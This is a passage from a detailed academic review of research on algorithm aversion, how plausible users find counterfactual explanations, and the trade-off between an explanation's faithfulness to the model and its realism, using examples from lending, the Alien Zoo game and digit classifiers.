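The best-known evidence that people abandon erring algorithms comes from five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which had final samples of 361, 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 people. In three of the studies, participants acted as university admissions officers and used real application data to predict how past business students had ranked among their classmates on a measure of success. In the other two, participants ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

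In the first study, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results. A third group did both, and the control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus in the next round. The choice applied to all ten forecasts, and each forecast within five percentile points of the truth paid a dollar.

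The model was the better choice in every study. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's when the forecasts were about students, and 90–97% more when they were about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though 83% of those who saw both forecasters had seen the model do better. The effect remained in the last study, where participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in one's own judgment cannot fully explain it.

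*Reproducing the original findings*, an online reanalysis of the largest study, gives the number of people who made each choice:

| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

Overall, 57% of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to about one participant in seven. Seeing their own errors did not significantly change people's choices. The effect was stronger in the first study of business students, where the correlation between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model was about 0.38, compared with about 0.15 in the largest study (both estimated from the published tests).

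High expectations may explain part of the effect. Before seeing any forecasts, people in the largest study thought the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. After seeing its forecasts, they lowered their estimate to about 15. But people had also overestimated themselves. They expected to get nearly 17 states exactly right and got about two, yet learning this did not lead them to favor the model. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021) describe the same pattern in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, with trust and use both falling further after an algorithm's errors than after a human's.

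Keane and colleagues do not cite these experiments directly for their claim. They cite a review by Burton, Stein and Jensen (2020), *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making*, which covers 61 articles published between 1950 and 2018. The review groups the proposed causes and remedies under five themes:

- what users expect of the algorithm and how expert they are;
- how much control they keep over the decision;
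- what incentives they have;
- whether the algorithm suits the way they think;
- whether people and algorithms work from different ideas of what is rational.

Burton and colleagues also write that relatively little is known about when people accept or reject an algorithm's output. Their review gives Keane and colleagues good reason to worry about aversion. But it does not support a prediction that a method will fail if it sometimes gives implausible explanations, because it describes aversion as depending on the user and the setting.

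### Do people distrust algorithms in general?

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight, but some people were told it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants.

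Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved from their first guess toward the advice. On average, people moved 45% of the way when they thought an algorithm had produced the advice, and 30% when they thought it came from people. A 45% move would take someone who first guessed 143 pounds, and was advised 163, to 152. People also preferred algorithmic advice when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. Researchers who tried to predict the result for romantic attraction expected the opposite.

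The preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was people's own estimate. In a version of the airline task, 88% chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also gave less weight to algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. This matters for explanations because professionals are likely to see more of them.

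These findings do not contradict those of Dietvorst and colleagues, because participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. The control groups in the earlier study had not seen mistakes either, and they also chose the model more often than the human. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, although it is about how people respond after seeing an error. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) distinguish a preference for humans over algorithms that generally perform better from "softer" forms of aversion, in which people prefer humans in the abstract, without clear evidence about which performs better.

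Keane and colleagues' argument only requires people to react badly after an error, so evidence that they initially trust algorithms is a limited reply to it. A 1999 experiment by Jaap Dijkstra, which Logg and colleagues mention, challenges the argument more directly, because participants still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err.

Recent meta-analyses find that people's reactions to AI vary with the setting. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI, by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for the decision to be tailored to the individual. Otherwise they preferred humans, by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. An absurd explanation could push people toward preferring humans if it made a system look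 less capable, but people might tolerate a few such explanations from a system with a strong reputation.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 effects from about 76,000 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. It describes consumers' resistance to AI as strongly dependent on context, changing rapidly, and often an artifact of how researchers study it. Only 67 of the effects were behavioural. The rest were for responses such as attitudes and intentions, which are weaker evidence of whether people would stop using a system. Neither meta-analysis isolates what people do after seeing an error, so both are better evidence of the trust users bring to a system than of how they lose it.

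### What recent experiments show about errors

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people's use of an AI tool changes as they see more errors. 577 American adults watched a tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions, and it failed one, three or five times depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. A random draw set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, participants' best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

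People who had seen the tool fail once bid an average of 27 cents for it, compared with 24 cents after three failures and 21 cents after five. They were still willing to pay for it when it had failed half the time. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The actual bids fell by 6 cents, compared with 20 cents in this calculation. Part of the gap may arise because participants had to write their own instructions and could have doubted their ability to do so, but they did not overreact to the additional errors.

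Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to do more damage than failures on hard ones. Earlier studies suggested that people judge a system as less accurate when it fails at something easy. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, not a significant difference. But easy failures did lower people's stated expectations of how useful AI would be to them significantly more than hard failures did. Every group saw at least one failure, so the experiment cannot show the effect of the first one. If users leave after a single bad result, the loss would already have happened in all three groups. The experiment also had no human alternative, so it does not test whether people treat algorithms more harshly than they treat other people.

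Recent work by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman also supports Keane and colleagues. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* reports four experiments on blatant mistakes, which even people with limited expertise can confidently recognise. People avoided algorithms after seeing such mistakes. In a numerical estimation task and a reasoning task with a language model, blatant mistakes put people off more than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. Blatant mistakes also appeared to contribute to algorithm aversion in a direct replication of an influential earlier study.

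A 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job would be a blatant mistake by this definition, because people can see the problem without knowing anything about lending. Lay people, at least, would not see an implausible pattern in a brain recording as a blatant mistake. The likely damage therefore depends on the kind of data and the user's knowledge, and a formula that scores distance from the training data measures neither. Müller-Trede and colleagues also found that after a blatant mistake, people avoided another person much as they avoided an algorithm. This suggests that having a bank employee write the explanations would not solve the problem if the employee made equally obvious mistakes.

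Whether people judge algorithms more harshly than humans also depends on what they regard as normal. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies with 1,199 people in total. In the first, participants read about a college that tested either an admissions officer or an algorithm on 100 old applications. Thirty came from students who had failed to graduate, and the officer or algorithm missed 16 of them. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how serious and worrying these errors were.

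When the description presented human officers as the usual method, the algorithm's errors received an average rating of 5.01 and the officer's 4.23. When it presented algorithms as the usual method, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31, mostly because people judged the officer's errors more harshly. Familiarity with automated decisions may therefore reduce the bias against algorithms without making people much more tolerant of algorithms' mistakes.

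Organisations may be able to reduce aversion in other ways. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) analysed experiments on interventions to reduce it. The approaches they consider most promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective.

### Is an odd explanation like a wrong forecast?

In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants saw each forecast beside the true result, so they could not miss the error. A loan applicant has no correct counterfactual to compare with the one she received, so she has to recognise the problem from her own knowledge of the world. If she doesn't, her trust may not fall, even when a formula would score the explanation as very poor.

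Even when she does notice, the decision may be correct. Suppose the bank correctly refuses a 22-year-old who would have defaulted, and tells her that it would have approved her with ten years in work. The explanation is absurd, but it may still be accurate, since the model might really approve a 22-year-old with ten years in work. A wrong forecast is evidence that a model performs badly at its task, whereas an odd counterfactual may only show that it behaves strangely for applicants who will never exist.

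Users may not draw this distinction, but they could reach several conclusions. They might decide that the classifier is unreliable, as Keane and colleagues' argument requires. They might instead blame the separate program that produces the explanations, and ignore the explanations while continuing to rely on the decisions. Or they might assume that they have misunderstood. An explanation method that everyone ignores has also failed, but that harms the organisation much less than losing the whole system. The experiments on forecasts cannot show which conclusion people reach, because participants judged a single model whose forecasts were plainly wrong. Answering the question requires experiments that vary the quality of the explanations while keeping the decisions the same.

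The comparison could also understate the harm. Most people who receive an automated decision never find out whether it was right. A refused applicant will not learn whether she would have repaid the loan, so the explanation may be her only evidence of the system's quality. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people may feel more comfortable with an algorithm they can understand, but less willing to use it if transparency makes its errors obvious. An implausible counterfactual could also make people less willing to use a classifier, even when it is accurate.

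How easily people can leave the system also differs between the two settings. Participants in the forecasting studies could switch to a human and lose only part of their expected bonus. A doctor can likewise stop using an optional diagnostic tool. A loan applicant cannot choose how the bank reaches its decision. She can complain, ask for a human review or go to another lender, but all of these take effort. If she stops trusting the system, this may therefore have little immediate effect on whether the bank keeps it.

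We also can't learn much about occasional failures from the forecasting studies, because the model in them usually missed. Judging by the bonuses in the first study, it came within five percentile points of the truth less than a fifth of the time. In the largest study, it ranked only 12% of states exactly right, yet 43% of the participants who saw its forecasts still chose it. A counterfactual method that fails 5% of the time would give users about 19 acceptable explanations for every bad one. Users might forgive a rare failure more easily, or they might find it more striking because the other explanations were good. The gradual decline that Anthis and colleagues observed makes it more likely that each additional failure reduces trust somewhat than that a few failures eliminate it, although their experiment doesn't show how much the first failure reduces it.

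## The view that the closest counterfactual serves users best

Some researchers put a counterfactual's closeness to the query ahead of its fit with the training data, because users know their own case but not the data. A loan applicant, for example, knows her own application but has never seen the bank's training data. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists 25 papers that use or discuss measures of small change, and gives the usual reason that small changes keep counterfactuals understandable and believable. Kuhl and colleagues make a fuller case, drawing on philosophy and psychology to explain an unexpected experimental result.

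### Close worlds and believable ones

In the 1970s the philosopher David Lewis proposed that counterfactual statements are about the possible worlds most like our own. "If she had caught the bus, she would have been on time" is true if she arrives on time in the worlds where she catches the bus and as little else as possible is different. The Wachter method follows a similar rule by searching for the smallest change.

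Lewis was explaining what makes counterfactual statements true, not what makes people believe them. De Brigard, Henne and Stanley (2021), in *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility*, tested whether similarity affects what people find plausible in seven studies with 6,405 people. The more similar an imagined world seemed to the actual one, the more plausible people found the event in it. People who attended to the differences between the two worlds tended to find the event less plausible, and those who attended to what was identical tended to find it more plausible. An explanation that lists five changes to an application might therefore seem less believable than one that lists a single change, whatever the bank's data contain.

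This supports the closest counterfactual only if a distance formula measures similarity as people do. For the 22-year-old who would need ten years of work experience, the formula counts one modest change. But a world where she has that experience at 22 would require a different childhood and perhaps different laws. That world is arguably further from ours than one in which she is older.

There is some evidence that people use causal reasoning to judge whether a counterfactual is plausible. *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants learned about a fictional animal's diet and answered questions such as how much it could plausibly have eaten on a day when it ate one berry. When the amount eaten was a clue to a hidden cause, participants inferred the state of that cause and used it to judge the alternatives. This fits a theory that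 people find a possibility plausible if small changes to the causes of what happened could have produced it. On this theory, a counterfactual that gives an applicant seven more years of work at the same age should seem implausible, because no small change to her life could produce it.

People may also compare an imagined case with something other than the actual one. In *Possibility Judgments May Depend on Assessments of Similarity to Known Events*, by Goulding and Friedman, participants read about 80 ordinary, unusual and impossible events. Ratings of whether the events were possible correlated strongly with ratings of whether they resembled events that participants knew had happened. This is more like comparing a counterfactual with the data than with the query. Kuhl and colleagues also mention a model of plausibility as fit with prior knowledge, which Mark Keane and Louise Connell developed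 long before Keane wrote about counterfactual explanations. Similarity evidently matters to people, but psychological research does not show that they judge it only against the query.

### Learning from a small change

The other argument for the closest counterfactual is that it helps users learn. When a counterfactual differs from the query in only one feature, users can tell that this feature changed the decision, but when it differs in four, they have to work out which ones mattered. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that larger differences increase users' cognitive load and so hamper learning.

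They also suggest that a close counterfactual makes people feel they have just missed a better outcome. This feeling is unpleasant, but it motivates them to do better, as when a student falls one mark short of a higher grade. Psychologists who study counterfactual thinking believe that one of its functions is to guide future behaviour in this way.

A third possibility is that people find small changes believable because they are easy to imagine. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described plausible events as those that are easy to imagine. But *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking* (Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard, 2026) found that the plausibility of alternative versions of past events did not depend on how hard they were to simulate.

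### The Alien Zoo experiment

Kuhl and colleagues compared closest and plausible counterfactuals in a game called the Alien Zoo, in which the player is a zookeeper who must find out what to feed a pack of aliens. Nobody has experience of feeding aliens, so no player starts with an advantage or a mistaken belief. They had introduced the game in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), where players who received counterfactuals did better than those who received no explanation.

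In each round, the player chooses up to six leaves of each of five plants. A decision tree, a model made of nested if-then rules, uses this choice to predict a growth rate between 0 and 2, and the game multiplies the pack's size by that rate. The underlying rule is that more of plant 2 makes the pack grow, but only if the diet also includes one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 have no effect.

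Players started with ten aliens and fed them for 12 rounds. After every second round, the game showed them their last two choices and, for each, a diet that would have worked better. One group saw the closest such diet. The other saw better diets drawn only from the model's training data, which Kuhl and colleagues called computationally plausible. They expected the plausible group to feed its aliens better, decide faster and identify the important plants more accurately, because representative cases should help people form an accurate picture of the data.

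They recruited 100 people in November 2021 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site. They paid each person four dollars and promised the ten best performers a two-dollar bonus. They then excluded 26 people under rules set in advance, mostly for careless or repetitive answers, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

The closest group ended with more aliens. The two groups did not differ reliably in the first ten rounds, but the closest group was ahead by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12, conventionally medium-to-large and large differences. The difference averaged over the whole game was not significant (p = 0.112). The evidence for an effect comes from how the gap changed over the rounds (p = 0.017), and Kuhl and colleagues say this effect is relatively small and needs confirmation in larger studies.

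The other measures did not favour the closest group:

| Measure | Closest | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Plants correctly judged relevant or not, when asked for the relevant ones (out of 5) | 2.85 | 3.21 |
| The same, when asked for the irrelevant ones (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| Average agreement that the feedback helped | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Average agreement that the player could use it | 3.78 | 3.61 |
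| Average agreement that it would help others | 3.75 | 3.65 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the groups took about equally long to decide and reported inconsistencies in the feedback about equally often. Random answers to the questions about plants would score 2.5 on average. The plausible group beat that on both questions, but the closest group beat it only when naming irrelevant plants. This casts some doubt on the idea that small changes show people which features matter, since the players who fed their aliens best were no better at saying why the diet worked.

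Pack size is also an imperfect measure of learning because it compounds. Suppose one player's diet multiplies the pack by 1.3 every round and another's by 1.4. Neither player learns anything during the game, yet after 12 rounds the first has about 233 aliens and the second about 567. A widening gap shows that one group fed its aliens better at some stage, but not that its players were still learning faster at the end.

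Kuhl and colleagues excluded ten people from the closest group and 16 from the plausible group, which adds some uncertainty. Chance could easily produce that imbalance, but one rule excluded players who kept repeating a diet that wasn't working. If the plausible explanations confused more people, this rule would have removed some of the evidence.

### What "plausible" meant in the game

Kuhl and colleagues took the plausible diets from a sample of 10,922 cases, drawn from a larger dataset that contained each of 32,768 combinations of plants equally often. The sample therefore covered at most a third of the combinations. The researchers deliberately kept it sparse so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ.

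In the game, no combination of plants is impossible or even unusual, so nothing corresponds to a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job. When the closest counterfactual fell outside the sample, it was because the random draw had missed it. Players also could not learn from the sample which plants tend to go together, because none do. The plausible group was therefore given larger changes without any benefit.

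An example shows how this might have hurt them. Suppose a player feeds the aliens two leaves of plant 1, five of plant 2, four of plant 3, three of plant 4 and one of plant 5. Plant 2 has no effect here, because there is too much of plant 4 and too little of plant 5. Removing one leaf of plant 4 would fix the diet, and a player who saw only that change would almost certainly see that plant 4 mattered. If the sample didn't include the corrected diet, the game might have shown one that also had one more leaf of plant 1 and one fewer of plant 3. The player had no way of knowing that these two extra changes were irrelevant.

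The experiment is therefore good evidence against restricting counterfactuals to training cases when cases outside the training data are just as realistic. Many methods that aim for plausibility do not have this restriction, including the density method of Artelt and Hammer, two of the three Alien Zoo researchers. Every combination is equally common in the alien world, so an accurate density estimate would have excluded none of them, and the closest counterfactual would also have been the plausible one.

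Kuhl and colleagues interpret this differently. They argue that players without prior knowledge could not judge which diets were likely, so they may have judged plausibility by similarity to their own choice and found the closest diets more plausible. That is possible, but the survey did not ask players how plausible they found the diets. Kuhl and colleagues limit their conclusion to novices exploring an unfamiliar subject. A loan applicant is not in that position, because she knows that people do not start careers at 12.

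The difference between the groups also appeared only after players had seen about ten counterfactuals, whereas a refused applicant may see one. The experiment did not measure trust or let players abandon the system, so it does not directly test Keane and colleagues' prediction. The similar survey answers are weak evidence that the type of counterfactual makes no difference to how people feel. In a later Alien Zoo study by the same team, *For Better or Worse* (2023), players who were shown how they could have done better outperformed those who received no explanation. Yet Ulrike Kuhl told AIhub, in *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), that the groups' subjective experience did not differ. If players reported the same experience with a useful explanation as with none, their answers could easily fail to show a difference between two kinds of explanation.

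### Closeness in familiar domains

Kuhl said in the same interview that it was still unclear whether the results would generalise, and that her team planned to study more realistic settings. There appears to be no direct replication with loans, medicine or another familiar subject. In the most similar studies, researchers asked participants which explanations they preferred but did not measure what the participants learned.

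Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, showed crowd workers pairs of counterfactuals and asked which was more satisfying. The counterfactuals came from DiCE, which extends Wachter's method to produce several different counterfactuals with small changes; from FACE, which always ends at a real case; or from a compromise the researchers had designed. They expected people to prefer FACE and to like DiCE least.

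In 430 comparisons about credit and 573 about income, people showed no significant preference for any method. In 481 comparisons about lung cancer, they preferred DiCE to FACE (p = 0.014). The Alien Zoo result was in the same direction, but with three pairs of methods on three datasets, one result this strong could well be a coincidence.

Many participants said they wanted more changes because a longer list seemed more detailed. In the credit comparisons, they explicitly cited more detail as the reason for 28 choices and fewer changes for only two. In the income comparisons, they cited more detail for at least 40 choices and fewer changes for eight. One participant rejected a counterfactual because its changes were too few to raise someone's income above 50,000 dollars. Delaney and colleagues found, in a study with images, that people who draw their own counterfactuals do not keep to minimal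 changes either.

Participants also objected to implausible details, such as a 99-hour working week. But a counterfactual can seem implausible even when it is a real case. One participant complained that a counterfactual from FACE gave a doctorate to someone in technical support, a combination that had presumably occurred in the data.

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, looked more closely at what counts as a small change. They used this measure of distance between an application *x* and a counterfactual *x′*:

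Σ *wᵢ* · |*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*| / range*ᵢ*

The formula divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and multiplies the result by a weight *wᵢ*, which represents how hard the feature is for the person to change. When every weight is 1, the formula measures ordinary proximity.

The weights can reverse a ranking. In Choudhury and colleagues' artificial data, incomes run from 10,000 to 500,000 dollars and loans from 1,000 to 50,000. Earning 5,000 dollars more is a change of about 0.010 of the income range, and borrowing 1,000 dollars less is a change of about 0.020 of the loan range. Ordinary proximity ranks the pay rise as closer, although many applicants would find it far easier to borrow a little less. If an applicant considers income three times as hard to change as the loan amount, the weighted distance for the pay rise becomes about 0.031, and the smaller loan is then the closer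 option.

In a pilot study, 20 crowd workers each made 20 choices between a counterfactual that was closer by ordinary proximity and one that was closer under weights chosen by the researchers. They picked the former about 64% of the time. This is above chance, but participants often disagreed with the researchers' weights. One participant, for example, would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than asked for a smaller loan.

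Choudhury and colleagues then interviewed 41 people twice. They estimated each person's weights from her choices in the first interview, and in the second they offered her counterfactuals based on those weights. People chose the option that was closer by their own weights over one that was closer by ordinary proximity 80% of the time. They also had limits on what they would accept. One participant would not accept any credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of punctual payments. According to Choudhury and colleagues, an earlier study by Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima found no correlation between people's willingness to accept a counterfactual and its proximity or sparsity.

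These results support a revised proximity view, in which the best counterfactual is the one the user judges would take the least effort to reach. They cannot show whether people would accept an impossible counterfactual if it were closer, because Choudhury and colleagues removed implausible changes, such as a fall in income, before showing anyone the options.

### Is the closest counterfactual good advice?

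Someone who plans to reapply needs advice that works in her circumstances, most of which the classifier has no data on. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested what happens when a counterfactual conflicts with those circumstances. "Recourse" is the field's term for helping people reverse a decision.

Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had been turned down for internships. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills, and a simple model used these ratings to accept or refuse the application. Participants chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters, and each course added one star. They had to get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the student was struggling to pay rent and might be evicted. They earned a bonus of ten cents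 for a successful plan that took one semester, five cents for two and one cent for three, although every successful plan took at least two.

In the first experiment, with 100 people in the analysis, participants sometimes saw a counterfactual, which was the nearest set of skills that the model would accept. At other times they saw "reason codes", a ranked list of the three most important skills. With half of the timetables, students could finish the counterfactual's courses in two semesters. With the other half, those courses took three semesters, although a different successful plan took only two. A third experiment, with 102 people, replaced the single counterfactual with two.

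| | One counterfactual | Reason codes | Two counterfactuals | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% | 88.1% | 72.3% |
| Semesters needed, timetable fits the advice | 2.00 | 2.08 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Semesters needed, timetable conflicts with it | 2.90 | 2.47 | 2.95 | 2.36 |

The semester figures cover only successful applications. A single counterfactual got no more students accepted than the ranked list did. Students finished slightly sooner when the counterfactual suited the timetable, but when it didn't, they needed almost half a semester longer because most participants followed the advice closely and overlooked the faster plan. Participants who had only the list thought about timing more often and worked around the gaps in the timetable. A second experiment replaced the counterfactual with a bar chart of each skill's importance, which did no better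 than the list, and slightly worse when the timetable was awkward.

Showing two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate considerably. It also helped with a third kind of timetable, where one plan took two semesters and the other took three. Students needed 2.13 semesters on average in that case, compared with 2.34 for the list. But when both plans conflicted with the timetable, showing two counterfactuals was no better than showing one.

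A more plausible counterfactual would not have solved this problem. The advice failed because the timetable was not among the model's features, so no measure of closeness or density could have taken it into account. The dataset contained every possible combination of skills, so the nearest accepted case was also within the data, and Upadhyay and colleagues did not compare it with a more typical one. The participants were also advising invented students and did not face the consequences themselves.

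Asking users which explanation they liked would not have revealed the problem either. In the first experiment, 74% of participants preferred the counterfactual to the list, mainly because it gave them specific numbers to aim for.

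## The view that an explanation must first be true to the model

Closeness and plausibility are meant to make explanations more helpful or believable to users. Some researchers argue that an explanation must first describe the model truthfully. The lending model that approves anyone with at least ten years in work really would approve the impossible 22-year-old. This is worth knowing because it shows that the model never checks an applicant's work history against her age, so someone who lied, or who typed 13 years instead of 3 by mistake, would get the loan.

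Suppose the bank's method instead returns the 29-year-old with ten years in work. The model would approve her too, so the explanation is accurate in that respect. But it changes both age and years worked, which suggests that both matter, and this model ignores age. It also doesn't show that the model accepts impossible histories. A developer who saw only explanations like this could put the model into use without finding the defect.

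In *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) follow Jacovi and Goldberg in separating an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, or power to convince the user. Their example is an image classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. An explanation that pointed to the dog's ears would convince most people but would be wrong. Rizzo and colleagues call plausibility important but not essential, especially in medicine, where a convincing but inaccurate account of a diagnosis could lead to deaths.

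### How a generator can hide a fault

Any counterfactual that changes the decision is accurate in the sense that the model does assign it to the new class. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, show that very different images can meet this standard. They trained an ordinary neural network to read handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy, then used three methods to turn a nine into a seven. The Wachter method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original nine. A method that looks for inputs the classifier labels with high confidence returned something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the codes of a generative model, returned a convincing seven. The classifier gave all three images a very high probability of being a seven.

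The two unconvincing images show that the classifier puts shapes in the "seven" class that nobody would call a seven. Someone who saw only REVISE's convincing image might conclude that the classifier had learned what a seven looks like. That image looked right because the generative model had learned the shape from the training data, and the classifier only had to put the result in the right class. Altmeyer (2026) writes in his doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, that developers can inadvertently "whitewash" an untrustworthy model this way.

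*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that a generated image may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's assumptions about images, or accidents of the search, and that it can be difficult to tell which. Suppose a generator trained on hospital scans has learned that very sick patients usually have a tube in the chest. Its counterfactual for a healthy patient might add a tube along with the signs of disease, and a doctor could not tell which the classifier responds to. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) raises a similar concern about a method that relies on a network outside the classifier, called an encoder, to compress images into codes.

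### Measuring what a classifier has learned

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual *I′* plausible if it comes from *p*(*I* | *y′*), the true distribution of cases in the target class *y′*. They call it faithful if it comes from *p*_θ(*I* | *y′*), the distribution that the model, with its learned weights θ, associates with that class. For a loan, the true distribution covers people who are creditworthy, and the model's distribution covers whatever the model has learned to associate with creditworthiness.

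An ordinary classifier does not come with such a distribution, but its scores imply one. A neural network gives each class a raw score before it calculates probabilities. Altmeyer and colleagues call the negative of the target class's score the energy, ℰ, and treat inputs with low energy as likely members of the class. To collect examples, they start from random values and repeatedly apply this step:

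*I*ⱼ₊₁ = *I*ⱼ − (ε²/2) ∇ℰ(*I*ⱼ | *y′*) + ε*r*ⱼ

Here ε sets the step size and *r*ⱼ is random noise. Each step moves the input slightly toward a higher score, while the noise keeps the examples varied. For the lending model, this would produce applicants whom the model scores as typical approvals, whether or not such people could exist.

A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these generated examples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real cases of the target class.

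Altmeyer and colleagues' own method, ECCCo, searches for the input that minimises

loss(*I′*, *y′*) + λ₁*d*(*I*, *I′*) + λ₂ℰ(*I′* | *y′*) + λ₃Ω(*I′*)

As in the Wachter method, the first two terms push the search to reach the target and stay close to the query. The energy term pulls the search toward inputs that the model scores as typical of the class. The last term, Ω, penalises uncertainty using conformal prediction, which uses data held back from training to work out which labels could reasonably apply to an input. A familiar input may get one label and an unusual one several, and Ω grows with the number of labels. None of this requires a separate generative model. The ECCCo+ variant searches only along the main directions in which the data vary, which brings back some information from outside the classifier.

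This kind of faithfulness favours clear cases over the closest counterfactual, which lies just across the decision boundary with a score that is barely high enough. The energy term pulls the search toward those clear cases. If the lending model's score kept rising with years worked, a strong energy term could push the search to a 22-year-old with 40 years of work. Altmeyer and colleagues report that their search sometimes overshoots unless they restrain this term.

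### Results for weak and strong models

Altmeyer and colleagues tested the methods on eight datasets. The most revealing comparison is between groups of ordinary networks and groups of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic cases as well as to classify them. The ordinary networks are "weak" only in the sense that they have learned a poor picture of the data. They may still classify accurately. These are the average scores on a dataset of Californian house prices and one of borrowers:

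| Data and model | Unfaithfulness: Wachter | REVISE | ECCCo | Implausibility: Wachter | REVISE | ECCCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, ordinary networks | 4.04 | 3.96 | 3.69 | 1.13 | 0.58 | 1.94 |
| Houses, joint energy models | 1.71 | 1.39 | 1.40 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Borrowers, ordinary networks | 4.10 | 4.09 | 3.84 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 2.13 |
| Borrowers, joint energy models | 1.31 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

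With ordinary networks, faithfulness and plausibility conflicted. On the house data, ECCCo's counterfactuals were 9% less unfaithful than the Wachter method's but 72% more implausible. With joint energy models, ECCCo's counterfactuals were 18% less unfaithful and 30% less implausible than the Wachter method's.

REVISE's counterfactuals were about equally plausible for both kinds of model, so an auditor who judged the models by that plausibility could not have told them apart. With ECCCo's counterfactuals, the auditor would have seen a large difference. This is good evidence for the whitewashing argument. But for the joint energy models, REVISE was about as faithful as ECCCo on the house data and more faithful on the borrower data. A generator therefore does little harm when the classifier has also learned the data well, but an auditor cannot tell from the generator's output whether the classifier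 has.

Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned plausible explanations. Their image results are less clear. They regard a convolutional network that read digits as having learned more than the simple network, but ECCCo's counterfactuals for it still scored as more implausible than the Wachter method's (0.387 against 0.335). All the unfaithfulness scores for that network lay between 0.248 and 0.250. Altmeyer later wrote that some of ECCCo's images looked more plausible than their scores indicated. He also acknowledges that the faithfulness measure favours ECCCo by construction. The measure requires calculating how the score responds to each input value, so it does not work for decision trees.

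### Definitions that require realism

Some researchers count realism as part of faithfulness. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a faithful counterfactual must be a realistic image, and realistic images very similar to it must also receive the new class. The change must also run in the direction that crosses the decision boundary most directly. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) requires the change to be plausible in practice and to produce a strong response from the classifier. It criticises several diffusion methods for achieving only the first. Under either definition, the barely altered nine is unfaithful, even though the classifier labels it a seven.

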